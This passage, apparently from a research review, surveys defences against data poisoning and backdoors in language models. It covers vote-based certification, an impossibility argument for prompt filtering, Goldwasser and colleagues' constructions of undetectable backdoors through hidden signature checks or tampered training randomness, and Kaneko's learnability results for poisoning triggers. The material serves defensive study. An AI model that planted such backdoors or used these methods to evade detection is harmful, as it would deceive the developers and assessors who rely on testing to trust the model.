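Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted this method from classifiers to generated text. They argue that preventing every change of wording is often unnecessary, since "coast" would have done no harm, and that a developer may care more about ruling out a particular harmful output. Ruling out one output is easier to guarantee. If no copy voted for "marmalade", an attacker who switched six votes from "harbour" to "marmalade" would leave the count at 8 for "harbour", 6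 for "coast" and 6 for "marmalade", so "harbour" would still win. The system can therefore tolerate six poisoned examples without recommending marmalade, but only three without any change of wording.

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test used an agent that chooses among software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The copies' combined vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. They did not compare the vote with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much accuracy they gave up for the guarantee.

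The slowdown is clearer. On a single processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel could cut this to 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made answers up to 5.9 times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantees for preference training were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into 20 parts and tested three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against one poisoned example, the guarantee that an attacker could not steer the model into a chosen harmful answer held for an average of 20 to 25 tokens. Against nine, it held for only 8 or 9. Averaged over a batch of 100 prompts considered together, the guarantee against nine examples rose to at least 21 tokens, because an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples can't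 necessarily spoil every answer at once. This batch guarantee protects an individual user less, because it covers only the average across answers.

With 20 parts, a vote can never withstand more than nine poisoned examples, because ten could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Protecting against the 100 examples that compromised Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent would take at least 201 parts, and protecting against the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments would take 501. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining mix into 501 parts would leave each copy of the model with about 12 billion tokens, roughly what Souly and colleagues used for their 600-million-parameter model. A vote among 501 models that small would be a poor substitute for one large model.

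Voting may help in practice even when the guarantee doesn't apply. Ghitu and Wicker used the attack from *PoisonBench* to poison 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote across 20 parts can provably withstand. The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Some of the reduction may be due to shorter training, since each copy trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

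The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer split. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could sway every vote. Ghitu and Wicker say that backdoors with triggers remain an open problem. The method is also poorly suited to guarding against a dishonest vendor, because it counts individual examples and one vendor's data could end up in every part. The developer could instead keep each vendor's data together in one part. A vote of 14 to 6 would then withstand three dishonest vendors, however many examples each had poisoned. But the copies might disagree more often, since each would have learned from a different kind of data.

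### What theory rules out

Some researchers have tried to prove that complete security is impossible. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST, the American standards institute, argues that no finite set of rules can block every unacceptable prompt to a model. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

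The proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n*". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for some prompt and a very large *n*. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one, and print the prompt. This program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement. So there must be true statements of this kind that the checker cannot prove.

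This probably does not establish the practical conclusion. The unprovable statements are about how far a program can compress a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, though it would be useless. The theorem also covers only prompts and the rules for blocking them, so it offers little evidence on whether an assessor can find poisoned training data. Vassilev accepts that defenders can keep improving their rules, since the proof gives attackers no method for evading them.

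*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains a more relevant result. It describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to sell a secret service that gets any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

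In one construction, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature to the finished model. The altered digits contain the signature, and the model approves any application that has a valid one. An outsider who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an application on which it differs from the version without the check, because that would require forging a signature. The bank would therefore find nothing with ordinary tests, however many applications it tried.

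The second construction works even against a bank that has the model's weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one. Their proof covers two simple kinds of model, not modern language models.

Both results assume that certain problems in cryptography or statistics have no efficient solution. They also assume that the person training the model is malicious. An outsider who only publishes web pages can't insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

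They also discuss what a customer could do without detecting the backdoor:

- The trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed method correctly, with random numbers it did not choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This works best when the customer needs only computing power and has already settled the method. It would not help if the agreed data contained poison.
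- The customer could train the model further, but the signature backdoor can survive this.
- The customer could add random noise to each input before the model reads it, which may destroy the hidden signal. The customer has to know roughly how large the signal is, and a trainer who expects the noise can design a stronger one.

CNAS favours a version of the first option for government purchases, in which developers prove facts about their training data and methods without revealing trade secrets. It considers the basic cryptographic techniques already available. Proving the broader properties that make a model trustworthy is harder than proving that a certain file was in its training data.

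The outlook is better when the attacker can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied whether such an attacker could plant a secret rule for recognising triggers that a defender would have no efficient way to work out. The argument that this is impossible is simple. Let *S* be a set of example inputs, each labelled according to whether it is a trigger. If training on *S* gives the model a working backdoor, then anyone with a similar set can run the same training and obtain

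$$h(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

where *B* is 1 if the backdoor activates on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The function *h* is then the defender's own copy of the rule, and it makes errors at the same rate as the attacker's model. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In another test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both the attackers' and the defenders' models did no better than chance on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised most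 of their training examples.

The result holds only if the defender has the model's weights and a representative set of correctly labeled triggers. The secret must also enter the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, so the result does not cover edited weights or training inputs designed around a secret key. Working out a rule from known triggers is also a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor.

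An assessor's remaining obstacle is therefore finding enough triggers. Kaneko tried to collect them with an existing detection tool, testing it on backdoors that activated only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the set had one or two strings, and roughly three times as many when it had three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also had access to the response the backdoor would produce, which an assessor examining an unfamiliar model would usually lack.
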